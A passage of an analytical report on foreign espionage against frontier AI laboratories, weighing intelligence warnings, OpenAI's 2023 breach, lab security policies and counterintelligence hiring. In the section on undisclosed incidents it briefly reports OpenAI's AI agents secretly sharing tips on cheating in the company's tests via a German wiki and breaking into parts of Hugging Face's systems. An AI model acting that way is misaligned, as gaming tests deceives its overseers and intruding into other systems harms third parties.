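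The most specific warning came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American networks. On 8 December 2026 it said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI laboratories' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). In the same statement the agency denied reports that it was slowing technology down, so the warning helped to justify its own work with the laboratories. The warning is still better evidence of intent than anything in the March assessment, because it identifies the targets. The NSA did not say in the warning whether any of the attempts succeeded.

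### London, The Hague and Beijing

Other Western services have published more about methods. In October 2023 Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said that Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online, often through professional networking sites. Laboratories can therefore watch for approaches by this route. But the figure includes everyone approached, whether or not they were recruited, and MI5 didn't explain how it calculated the figure.

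The Dutch intelligence service AIVD called China the greatest threat to the country's economic security in its annual report for 2022. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In February 2024 the AIVD and its military counterpart published a technical analysis of malicious software found on a small network that the Dutch armed forces used for unclassified research. They attributed the software to a Chinese state actor with high confidence. Other organisations could use the analysis to search their own equipment. A few months later the Dutch authorities said the same campaign had reached at least 20,000 devices worldwide. None of this concerned AI, but it shows that a service can sometimes publish evidence along with its conclusion.

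China's Ministry of State Security, which handles both foreign and domestic intelligence, issues very similar warnings about foreigners. In August 2023 it opened a public account on WeChat, the Chinese messaging service, and called on the whole of society to help catch spies. Its posts describe foreign agents who seek out Chinese experts online or pose as consultants. MI5 and the AIVD can only advise companies, whereas Chinese law requires the people the ministry addresses to report espionage. A revision of that law in July 2023 also extended the definition of espionage to cover any documents or data related to national security, so the ministry's idea of a stolen secret is broader than most Western readers would assume.

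Outside evidence supports one of the ministry's accusations. In September 2023 it said that American agencies had been hacking the servers of the telecommunications company Huawei since 2009. In 2014 *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* had reported on documents, leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that described such an operation. According to the documents, the NSA was looking for links between Huawei and the Chinese military and for ways to spy through the company's equipment. American officials maintain that they don't steal trade secrets to help American companies. That distinction matters to a commercial rival, but it would do little to reassure a Chinese AI laboratory whose designs were on a hacked server.

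### What China's travel limits suggest

China has reportedly also restricted the movements of its own AI experts. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials on their return. The following month, the technology news site *The Information* reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that had just become famous for its cheap and capable models, had handed their passports to its parent company.

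These measures are better evidence of what Beijing believes than a post on WeChat, because Beijing gives something up by imposing them. Researchers who stay at home miss conferences, collaborators and ideas. A government that accepts this loss presumably thinks its experts know things worth hiding. Those things would be algorithmic insights and plans, since model weights are too large to memorise. DeepSeek had also published its weights for anyone to download, so the passport restrictions can't have been meant to protect them.

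But the *Journal* reported that, besides wanting secrecy, officials feared the United States might detain an executive and use the case in negotiations, as they believed it had done after Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at American request in 2018. A company might also hold passports to stop rivals from poaching its staff. The limits therefore suggest that China values its researchers highly, but they don't show that it thinks it is ahead in any particular technique, or that foreign spies have already taken one.

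### Secrecy and outside checks

Agencies have a good reason to withhold their evidence. If the NSA announced that a particular Chinese institute had a particular laboratory's files, the institute would look for the leak. It might find an informant, who could be imprisoned or killed, or it might find a tapped connection and close it. The agencies would then miss the next theft. They can instead show the details to cleared officials and congressional committees, and the March assessment offers policymakers more information in a classified setting.

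This argument is strongest when the evidence comes from inside the foreign service and weaker when it comes from the victim's own computers, as in the Dutch case, because the attackers already know what they left there. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a cautious agency from one with little to report. An otherwise favourable commentary in The National Interest (2026) criticised the March assessment for hedging about specific cyber operations then under way. The agencies may have been vague to protect their sources or because they were unsure.

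Outsiders have occasionally been able to test a warning, and one about Chinese economic espionage held up well, at least for hacking. In October 2011 the American counterintelligence office told Congress that Chinese actors were the world's most active and persistent perpetrators of economic espionage, while conceding that the agencies often couldn't establish who was behind an intrusion. Sixteen months later Mandiant, a private security company, published its own evidence tracing one group of hackers to a Chinese military unit in Shanghai, and counted at least 141 victims in 20 industries. Mandiant sold protection against such attacks, so it had an interest in the result, but it released thousands of technical details that competitors could examine.

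The Justice Department's later campaign against Chinese espionage, the China Initiative, did worse. It began in 2018 to combat trade secret theft and other economic espionage. *MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of its cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose ties to China. The number of cases was therefore a poor measure of theft. This doesn't show that theft was rare, because undetected spies don't appear in court records. The department ended the programme in 2022.

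Mandiant could check the 2011 warning because it had investigated break-ins at many companies and was willing to publish its findings. There are far fewer frontier AI laboratories, so even an anonymous account might identify the victim. Outsiders will therefore usually depend on a laboratory to disclose its own breach.

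## OpenAI's 2023 breach and the reasons for discounting the threat

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. OpenAI kept the breach from the public until *The New York Times* revealed it in July 2024, citing two people who spoke anonymously. The fullest reprint is the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

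### What OpenAI knew and whom it told

The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff, at a meeting in April 2023, and the board about the breach, but they didn't tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They made this decision because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also thought that a private individual was responsible, one with "no known ties" to any foreign state, so they saw no threat to national security. After the story appeared, a spokesperson said the company had "identified and fixed the underlying security issue", according to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*.

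The first reason explains why OpenAI didn't warn its customers, but it doesn't show whether the company lost research. Employees were discussing research on the forum, and an important idea can fit in a message, so the hacker could have learned something valuable without accessing any code or weights. Nobody has published what the hacker read, so outsiders can't judge its value.

The second reason depends on evidence that OpenAI hasn't released. If the company had identified the hacker, its judgement may have been sound. But "no known ties" only describes what the company knew, and it didn't ask the FBI, which might have known more. A private individual can also later sell stolen material to a government.

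Many people in the industry would have shared OpenAI's view that little was at stake. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the *Times* in June 2024 that her company's latest technology would "probably not" do great harm to society in someone else's hands. Studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others had found it not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. Her assessment was fair given the evidence at the time, but it soon went out of date. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Amodei was also talking about harm to society, and a model that does no such harm can still help a competitor.

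### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on keeping future AI systems under control. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign states from stealing its weights or algorithmic insights. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that colleagues and some of the leadership had mostly found it helpful. A "major security incident" occurred a few weeks after he wrote it, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members. By his account, the board then pressed the leadership about security, the leadership was angry, and HR gave him an official warning.

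OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *The Information* that the company had dismissed him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a document of his own ideas about safety and security, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He had removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and he says employees shared such ideas with outsiders all the time. When he asked what was confidential in it, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do anything a human brain can do, by 2027 or 2028. He also says the company told him the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned.

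OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, said that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also disputed his descriptions of OpenAI's security. The company had not responded earlier to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, which gave his side.

Both sides agree that he raised concerns about security, and he admits sharing the document. They disagree about whether its contents were confidential and whether the memo counted against him. His account is much more detailed, but he is defending his reputation, and OpenAI hasn't published the document or the warning. As Patel suggested, the company may have objected to his going over his managers' heads rather than to what he wrote. In that case, he could have lost his job over the memo but not over the concerns in it, and both sides would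 be telling the truth.

The accounts also conflict on dates. The *Times* took the breach it had uncovered to be the one Aschenbrenner mentioned on the podcast, but Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with that breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. If so, he can't have written his memo at the company a few weeks before the breach. Either someone has the order of events wrong or there was a second incident in 2023 that nobody has described in public. The Star's shorter version of the article, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), omits Bourgeois's remark about the date, so its readers had no reason to suspect a second incident.

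The dispute affects how much weight to give to silence from inside a laboratory, though it doesn't show that any state stole anything from OpenAI. Employees who believe they could lose their jobs over a security complaint will complain less. Aschenbrenner also said he had turned down nearly $1 million in shares rather than sign the agreement required to get them, and Patel thought that anyone who had signed could not have given such an interview.

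### No confirmed theft of weights

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, although other breaches at AI companies had been reported. The 2023 Llama leak is not really an exception, since Meta had distributed the files itself. Later in 2026, American agencies warned about distillation and about foreign services targeting the laboratories, but they did not announce any theft of weights.

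If the weights of several leading models had been stolen years ago and their owners knew it, somebody would probably have talked by now. Hundreds of people work close to the weights, and AI companies are not good at keeping secrets. Many people would have reason to reveal such a theft, including journalists, former employees with a grievance, and officials who want tighter controls. Two insiders were enough to expose the 2023 breach, which was much less serious.

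But people can only talk about a theft that someone has noticed, and even after OpenAI's breach was noticed, it took more than a year to become public. The lack of reported thefts from the past twelve months is therefore weaker evidence than the lack of reports from 2023. A more recent episode, unrelated to spying, also shows how little a company may volunteer. For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents used a German programming wiki to exchange tips on cheating in the company's tests. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reported that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. No American law required the company to disclose it. European law gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, or two days in the worst cases,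 but the report needn't be made public.

OpenAI does disclose some incidents. In July 2026 it reported that its agents had broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then let three outside researchers examine the incident, but it set the terms of their review and limited it to roughly the week of the breach. A laboratory that suspected its weights had been stolen could limit an inquiry in similar ways, and a finding of "no evidence" would then depend on what the investigators had been allowed to examine.

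### No visible copy

Gladstone AI, a firm that advises American federal agencies, heard a different argument in interviews with people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other laboratories. It coordinated its work with the State Department, which said the findings did not necessarily represent the government's views. Edouard Harris, the firm's technology chief, told The Washington Times (2024) that a security official at one laboratory wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's own. Harris heard this from an insider relaying a conversation between the official and an employee, and Gladstone wouldn't name the laboratory. The wording may have changed in the retelling, but the argument is still worth testing.

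Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China has stolen a laboratory's model, and an 80 per cent chance that no recognisable copy would appear after a theft. Out of 1,000 such laboratories, 300 would have lost their model, and no copy would have appeared in 240 of those cases. No copy would have appeared in the 700 cases without a theft either. The chance of a theft when no copy has appeared is therefore 240 out of 940, or about 26 per cent, so the official's observation lowers the estimate by only four percentage points.

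The result depends on how often thieves show what they have taken:

| Chance that a thief shows nothing | Chance of theft when no copy has appeared |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 95% | 29% |

The official could reasonably relax if thieves nearly always displayed the models they stole. A company that steals a model to sell it has to offer customers a product, so for commercial thieves the figure might be 50 per cent or lower. But an intelligence service can use a stolen model for its own analysis or hacking, and gains nothing by entering it in a public ranking. Stolen algorithmic insights are even harder to spot, because the thief uses them to train a new model with different weights and different answers.

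The premise was also doubtful by the time the *Times* published its story, a month after Harris spoke. It described Chinese systems as nearly as powerful as the leading American ones. By mid-2026 the host of Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* called the latest Chinese releases, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, "very impressive". Anyone reassured by the lack of good Chinese models in 2024 should be alarmed by these releases.

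A foreign model can resemble a laboratory's own without any theft, because its developer may have relied on its own research, published work or distillation. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 laboratories had research stolen, and that 60 of them later saw a foreign model that looked like theirs. If one in ten of the other 700 also saw such a model, there would be 130 sightings in total. The chance of theft after a sighting would then be 60 out of 130, or 46 per cent, which is enough to justify an investigation but not an accusation.

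### Old secrets, missing chips and know-how

Some people who accept that theft is likely still doubt that it does much damage, partly because they think AI research doesn't stay secret or useful for long. Until a few years ago, laboratories published most of their important ideas. A thief who stole one gained perhaps a few months over somebody who waited for the paper, and better methods soon replaced many of these ideas. Even Aschenbrenner wrote in his June 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it wouldn't help China much.

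He replied that the leading laboratories had stopped publishing their advances, so outsiders could no longer get them by waiting for a paper. He expected American companies to pull years ahead if they kept their methods secret. The argument that stolen ideas lose value over time is also much stronger for a single theft than for continuing access. The ideas copied from OpenAI's forum in early 2023 have been losing value ever since, but an intruder who reads such a forum every week gets each new idea while it is still valuable.

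A second reason is that China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, which limits what a thief can do with stolen weights or methods, regardless of the laboratory's security. Aschenbrenner answered that better algorithms partly make up for missing chips, and that China might eventually build larger data centres than the United States. How much protection the shortage gives therefore depends on the year and on what was stolen.

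Patel added an objection about know-how. If a new training method is simple enough to explain briefly, he asked, why would Chinese researchers struggle to work it out themselves? And if it depends on an exceptional researcher's intuition, a spy can't copy it and would have to recruit the researcher. Chinese engineers would also have to adapt stolen code to different hardware. Aschenbrenner replied that the basic approach is quick to explain but that many details have to be right before it works.

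His answer covers the cases between Patel's two extremes. A list of settings that took hundreds of failed experiments to find is too long to fit on a napkin, hard to guess and easy to copy. Patel's objection still applies to everything else, and it is a good reason to doubt that stealing the files would be enough to catch up with their owner.

### When protection seems pointless or too expensive

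Some experts doubt that a company can keep out a determined state. An unnamed security specialist told Aschenbrenner that even after a crash programme by the laboratories, China could probably take the weights if that were its top priority. The specialist thought that reducing the chance to single digits would more or less require a government project. Gekker and colleagues call protecting weights from the most capable adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. A laboratory might conclude that it should spend its money on research rather than security.

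Most attackers are less capable than a leading state working at full effort, so a laboratory that can't stop such a state may still stop a criminal gang, a bribed contractor or a routine state operation. RAND estimates that even the most capable states can run only a handful of top-priority operations a year. Aschenbrenner pointed to trading firms whose employees told him they could give away the firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. These firms still keep their secrets, though they probably couldn't keep them from an intelligence service that badly wanted them. Gekker and colleagues treat the difficulty of stopping such attackers as a reason to develop hardware that would physically protect model weights.

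The argument is also hard to reconcile with the previous ones. Someone who says both that states can't be stopped and that the lack of a visible copy shows nothing has been stolen must believe that foreign services could take the weights whenever they liked and have chosen not to.

The last reason for discounting the threat is that vetting, isolated networks and restricted communication all slow researchers down. Harris often heard people say that the Chinese would catch up if American laboratories took the time for such measures. Aschenbrenner replied that it is better to progress at 90 per cent of the normal pace and keep the national advantage than to lose the whole advantage to thieves. But that comparison assumes that without strict security everything leaks at once and is immediately useful.

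Suppose a laboratory makes 12 months of progress in a year, and its rival makes the equivalent of 8 months without stealing anything. The laboratory's lead grows by 4 months. If security measures slow the laboratory by 10 per cent, it makes 10.8 months of progress and its lead grows by 2.8. The measures are worth having if they prevent thefts that would advance the rival by more than the 1.2 months lost. If they prevent only half of the rival's gains from theft, those gains would have to exceed 2.4 months without the measures. A laboratory that has never estimated how far leaks advance its rival can't know whether the measures are worthwhile.

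Laboratories also have a commercial reason to get this calculation wrong. A laboratory that slows down alone loses customers to its American competitors, while the whole country benefits from keeping research from China. Aschenbrenner calls this a tragedy of the commons.

### Good reasons and convenient ones

OpenAI had an obvious interest in believing that a lone hacker had broken in, though that may well be what happened. It is more useful to ask what the company did to find out whether this explanation was true, and what it would have done differently if it wasn't, than to ask whether the explanation suited it.

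The arguments about compute, know-how and shelf life hold up well by this standard. Outsiders can check them against chip exports, published papers and the time rivals take to reproduce a result. New evidence could also overturn them. For example, a laboratory that discounted the threat because its rivals lacked chips would have to reconsider if they got more. The cost of security is real too, but a laboratory that cites it without estimating the loss that security would prevent leaves out the half of the calculation that could weaken its case.

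The lack of a visible copy and the hacker's lack of known ties to a foreign government are weaker reasons for discounting the threat, because in both cases a lack of information is taken as reassurance. The laboratory could have learned more by searching its own records for signs of copying, and OpenAI could have called the FBI. Companies may have had other reasons for not taking these steps, such as wanting to avoid publicity, but those reasons don't make foreign theft less likely.

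### Alarm without cases

Claims that the threat is serious need the same scrutiny. Harris told *The Washington Times* that American AI technology was "being stolen on a routine basis", but the newspaper's article mentions no instance. The careless habits that Gladstone described, such as employees working on their laptops at Starbucks, are evidence that spies had opportunities to steal research, but not that they did. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that all American AI laboratories were "fully penetrated" and that China was getting nightly downloads of their research, but he called this his own assumption.

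Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that the laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say whether he was right. The absence of a publicly known theft is only weak evidence that the laboratories are safe, and it hardly confirms a prediction of secret thefts. Fortune (2025) reported that he has since set up a hedge fund that invests along the lines of his essays, which gives him a financial interest in people taking AI seriously. He wrote the memo to OpenAI's board before he had the fund, so the fund can't explain why he wrote it.

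The boldest recent estimate comes from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning that AI could bring disaster. In October he said he was 90 per cent sure that there were Chinese spies at both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026). The reason it reports is that China can hack American AI companies and steal their information and technology, but it mentions no suspect, incident or document.

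China's ability to steal is well established, but it doesn't prove that a spy is in place. Coxon's claim can also be defended with a rough calculation. If each laboratory has 3,000 employees and one person in 1,000 in such jobs secretly works for China, the chance of at least one spy is about 95 per cent at each laboratory and, if the two are independent, about 90 per cent at both, which happens to be Coxon's figure. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chances drop to 26 and 7 per cent. Nobody has published evidence that would settle which rate is closer, and guessing it from employees' nationality would be unfair and unreliable.

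Coxon might know something he can't reveal, since he worked at Anthropic. *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) reports that he left before his shares vested, so he doesn't stand to profit if his statements raise the company's value. He is therefore less likely to be exaggerating for money, but he also wasn't there long, and a researcher wouldn't normally see the results of a counterintelligence investigation. A former employee could say "90 per cent" after seeing proof or after merely thinking about China's record, so without the evidence a listener should raise their own estimate only slightly. Coxon's figure could also be correct even if China had gained very little, because a spy might be a salesperson with no access to research.

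## What laboratories' security policies and hiring show

Laboratories know more than outsiders about attacks on their own systems, even if they publish little about them, so their security promises and spending may show how seriously they take foreign spies. Anthropic's promises are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document first issued in September 2023 and revised many times since. The policy calls for stronger protection for models that could do more harm.

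### Anthropic's line between criminals and states

In May 2025 Anthropic began applying a package of safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The package was for models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make weapons such as dangerous germs. In that month's version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company aimed to protect the weights of such models against "most attackers", and it listed which ones:

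| Attackers ASL-3 should stop | Attackers it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Activists, criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies | About ten non-state groups with the resources of a state |
| State hackers using broad, untargeted techniques | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| Employees with no access to the systems that process weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and anyone a state has recruited |

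On RAND's scale the line falls roughly between OC3 and OC4, so even a routine state operation against the company was outside the promise.

Anthropic called the excluded employees "sophisticated", but it defined the term by access rather than skill, so the exclusion covered the people who could most easily take the weights. Until that month it had excluded only "highly sophisticated" insiders working for a state. It explained that a weapons disaster was more likely if many people got hold of an unguarded model, which would probably happen through a trick that defeats the model's refusals rather than through theft. Anthropic therefore reasoned that the few employees able to steal the weights made little difference to the risk. This reasoning works if the thief keeps the model or sells it to a single buyer, but not if the thief posts the weights online, where anyone could get an unguarded model.

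A critic whose post is summarised in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused Anthropic of quietly weakening its insider protections. The accusation is only partly fair, because Anthropic announced the change on its website and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog, though it called the change "a minor revision".

Anthropic left targeted state programmes out of the threats ASL-3 was designed to stop because it expected tests to confirm that its models wouldn't meaningfully increase those programmes' ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons scientists has little need of a chatbot's advice on biological weapons. The exclusion therefore reflects a judgement about how much harm a theft would cause, not how likely one is. A state might also steal the weights to catch up in AI, which ASL-3 wasn't designed to prevent.

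### State attackers in the current policy

The 2025 policy also promised a higher standard, ASL-4, which would protect weights from states once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic withdrew that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separates its own plans from what it recommends to the whole industry:

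| What a model can do | Anthropic's own security plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new kinds | At least ASL-3 | Roughly SL4 |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Experimental security projects, and AI that searches development records for suspicious behaviour | Roughly SL4, plus protection against any insider, including the chief executive |

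Only the middle column describes what Anthropic intends to do regardless of its competitors. Anthropic hopes to meet the recommendations but says it can't commit to doing so on its own. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the references to SL4 and to insiders as senior as the chief executive, but Anthropic has not committed to either.

Anthropic (2026) justified the rewrite partly by arguing that the strongest protections might be impossible for one company to build. It cited RAND's 2024 verdict that SL5 was impossible, which RAND has since revised for running finished models. But Anthropic recommends only roughly SL4. It argued more convincingly that if a careful developer stops to build defences while careless ones carry on, the careless ones set the pace of development.

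The company still promises to delay its most powerful models if it clearly leads every competitor, or if all its close competitors have strong protections that it hasn't matched. It makes no such promise if some of its close competitors lack strong protections, which looks like the most likely of the three situations.

Under the SL4 recommendation, developers wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their model weights if a credible safety regime bound all of them. A policy meant to protect a company's sales or a country's lead could hardly include that exception. The exception shows that Anthropic is trying to prevent catastrophes, so a theft that just helped a rival catch up would matter only to the extent that it made a catastrophe more likely.

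### Goals and dates

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of security goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build a small model of its research environment under extreme security, including isolated networks, and measure how much this would reduce productivity. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. It also said it doubted isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and was planning to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on the physical security they would need.

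Anthropic wants to make most of the ordinary improvements on its list by July 2027, but it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. The models for which it recommends SL4 could therefore exist before it has finished these more basic improvements.

An incident in 2026 shows why basic security matters. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a credential for its models, then used the models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company cut off that access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any model weights. But Anthropic learned about it from an outside tip. It disclosed the episode in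 one of the risk reports required by its rewritten policy, which also weakened some of its earlier promises.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others

OpenAI also ties protection to what a model can do. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and during development too for one with "Critical" capability. In August 2026 the company could no longer rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. IT Brief New Zealand reported that OpenAI responded with isolated test environments, restrictions on network access, and stronger protection and encryption for the weights. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

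Encrypted weights are harder to steal, whatever the reason for encrypting them. But OpenAI took these steps because of what Astra might do, so they are poor evidence that the company had detected a foreign spy.

Google DeepMind used RAND's scale of security levels (SL) in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended security of roughly SL2 for models that could greatly help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. Elon Musk's xAI aimed in 2025 to prevent theft by motivated non-state attackers. Meta promised that year to protect its most dangerous models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, which lets the company decide how much protection is worth paying for.

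Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI thus all put defending against criminals ahead of defending against states, perhaps because criminals are easier to stop. A laboratory also couldn't test a promise to keep out Chinese intelligence, and might not know if it had broken that promise.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to be more careful in the document it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public in November 2026. In it, the company warned about job applicants with false identities and pressure on staff, which Constantin reported could come from competitors as well as state-backed actors.

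Companies that sell shares have to describe the important risks, and investors can sue if a company leaves one out and it later comes true. Listing a danger that never materialises does a company almost no harm by comparison, so lawyers tend to include everything. The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is 93 pages long (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, about four and a half times as long as Meta's. A risk's inclusion in such a list is therefore weak evidence that the company considers it likely.

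However, the warning about false applicants is stronger evidence than the one about pressure on employees. The warning about pressure covers only what "could" happen, and almost any technology company could write the same. Anthropic described the false applicants as something that had already happened, and inventing that would mislead its investors. It is therefore reasonable to accept that people with false identities have applied to Anthropic, and some may have been North Korean IT workers. The statement doesn't establish who sent them or whether any were hired.

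### Former spies and closed rooms

Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chip maker Nvidia hired 16. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports these counts from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment data, and puts most of the salaries between $200,000 and $500,000.

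The jobs have become more demanding as well. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, compares OpenAI's advertisements for insider-risk investigators. In early 2024 the company wanted at least three years' experience. It now wants a senior investigator with at least eight years and an American security clearance, who will pursue cases for months and also check suppliers. In an advertisement for an engineer to track hacking groups, Anthropic calls itself one of the targets that most interest state attackers. That sounds more alarming than Anthropic's *Previous goals*, where it wrote that it might face the world's best-resourced attackers "at some point in the future". The two statements are compatible, since most state operations are not top-priority ones, but employers also have to make the work sound important in job advertisements.

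OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, to its board in 2024. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI has also recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees. Anthropic's advisory council on national security includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

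Laboratories have also changed their offices. OpenAI has turnstiles, "tented spaces", and different access rules for private and public meeting rooms. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These barriers protect conversations and whiteboards rather than model weights, which suggests the companies worry about losing algorithmic insights, although their published policies deal mostly with weights.

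### What the spending shows

A company that spends money on protection presumably expects to avoid a loss at least as large. If all 56 people Anthropic hired over the three years still work there at $200,000 to $500,000 each, they cost $11 million to $28 million a year. This sets a very low minimum for the expected loss, much less than the cost of training one frontier model. The spending is consistent with an expected loss of $30 million or $30 billion. The hires are also only a small part of the security effort. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees on security and related work, which would be 150 to 300 people in a company of 3,000.

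The growth in counterintelligence hiring is harder to interpret. If Anthropic's total staff also grew by a factor of 3.7 between 2024 and 2026, counterintelligence made up the same share of its hiring needs as before. The new investigators also look for people who talk to journalists or rivals. Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers after an inquiry into leaks, and a company might want more investigators just to find leaks.

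AI laboratories may have hired some former intelligence staff to help them sell to the government. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) connects the rush to hire them with contracts from the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which could support AI companies if their share prices fall. This explanation fits a retired general on a board much better than an investigator who searches computer logs. Laboratories also wrote some of their security documents because of regulation. OpenAI said that its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a section on security, was focused on specific regulatory obligations.

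Anthropic's share sale gave it another reason to tighten its controls, but Nvidia, a public company since 1999, was hiring as well. Fear after the scandals of autumn 2026 can't explain much of the hiring either, because most of the year's recruits had probably accepted their jobs by October, when police arrested an OpenAI engineer over a hidden recording device.

*The New York Times* examined court records, interviewed more than 20 people, including former law enforcement officials and company employees, and concluded that foreign spies were targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The companies are most likely responding to a real increase in attempts, with the share sale and government contracts adding to the demand for security staff. Their hiring doesn't show whether the attempts are succeeding, because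 a company would hire the same way in either case.

### Should companies face states alone?

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, the political scientist Arnold (2025) compares the leading laboratories to privately owned nuclear plants and wants the government to regulate them by risk. Low-risk models would stay unregulated, while the most dangerous would need data centres that the government audits, staff with federal clearances, and secrecy laws covering both the models and the methods for building them. He presents the cost as a joint investment by the state and the companies.

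Companies have an incentive to protect their technology, but it covers only their own losses. They also lack some of the necessary powers. They can buy turnstiles and hire investigators, but they can't search classified records for an applicant's links to a foreign intelligence service or arrest the person who recruited her. Arnold fairly sets out the opposing view, that companies already have every reason to protect their technology and that the United States will stay ahead by innovating quickly and restricting China's access to chips.

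The clearances in Arnold's plan would shut out many foreign researchers, and its secrecy laws would make it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is safe. The plan also assumes that the government is willing to carry it out. IANS reports that the Trump administration has disbanded a strike force that the Justice and Commerce Departments had set up to combat technology theft, although the NSA says it is working with the laboratories.

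Companies can also use the need for government help as an excuse for not doing what they could do themselves. Anthropic's prototypes should show which parts of a laboratory secure against state espionage one company can build, and how much research it would lose by building them. The hardest case is a model that greatly speeds up AI research. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what success in AI safety would require, argued that any model able to speed up that research more than fivefold needs at least SL5. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 at that stage but doesn't promise to meet either level.

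## The Google case of Linwei Ding and how courts price trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files in 2022 and 2023 while he was becoming involved with start-ups in China. A jury convicted him of theft and economic espionage in January 2026, but in August the judge threw out the espionage verdicts. Few thefts from AI companies are so fully documented in public, because prosecutors had to present their evidence in court and the defence could dispute it.

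### Chip designs and data-centre software

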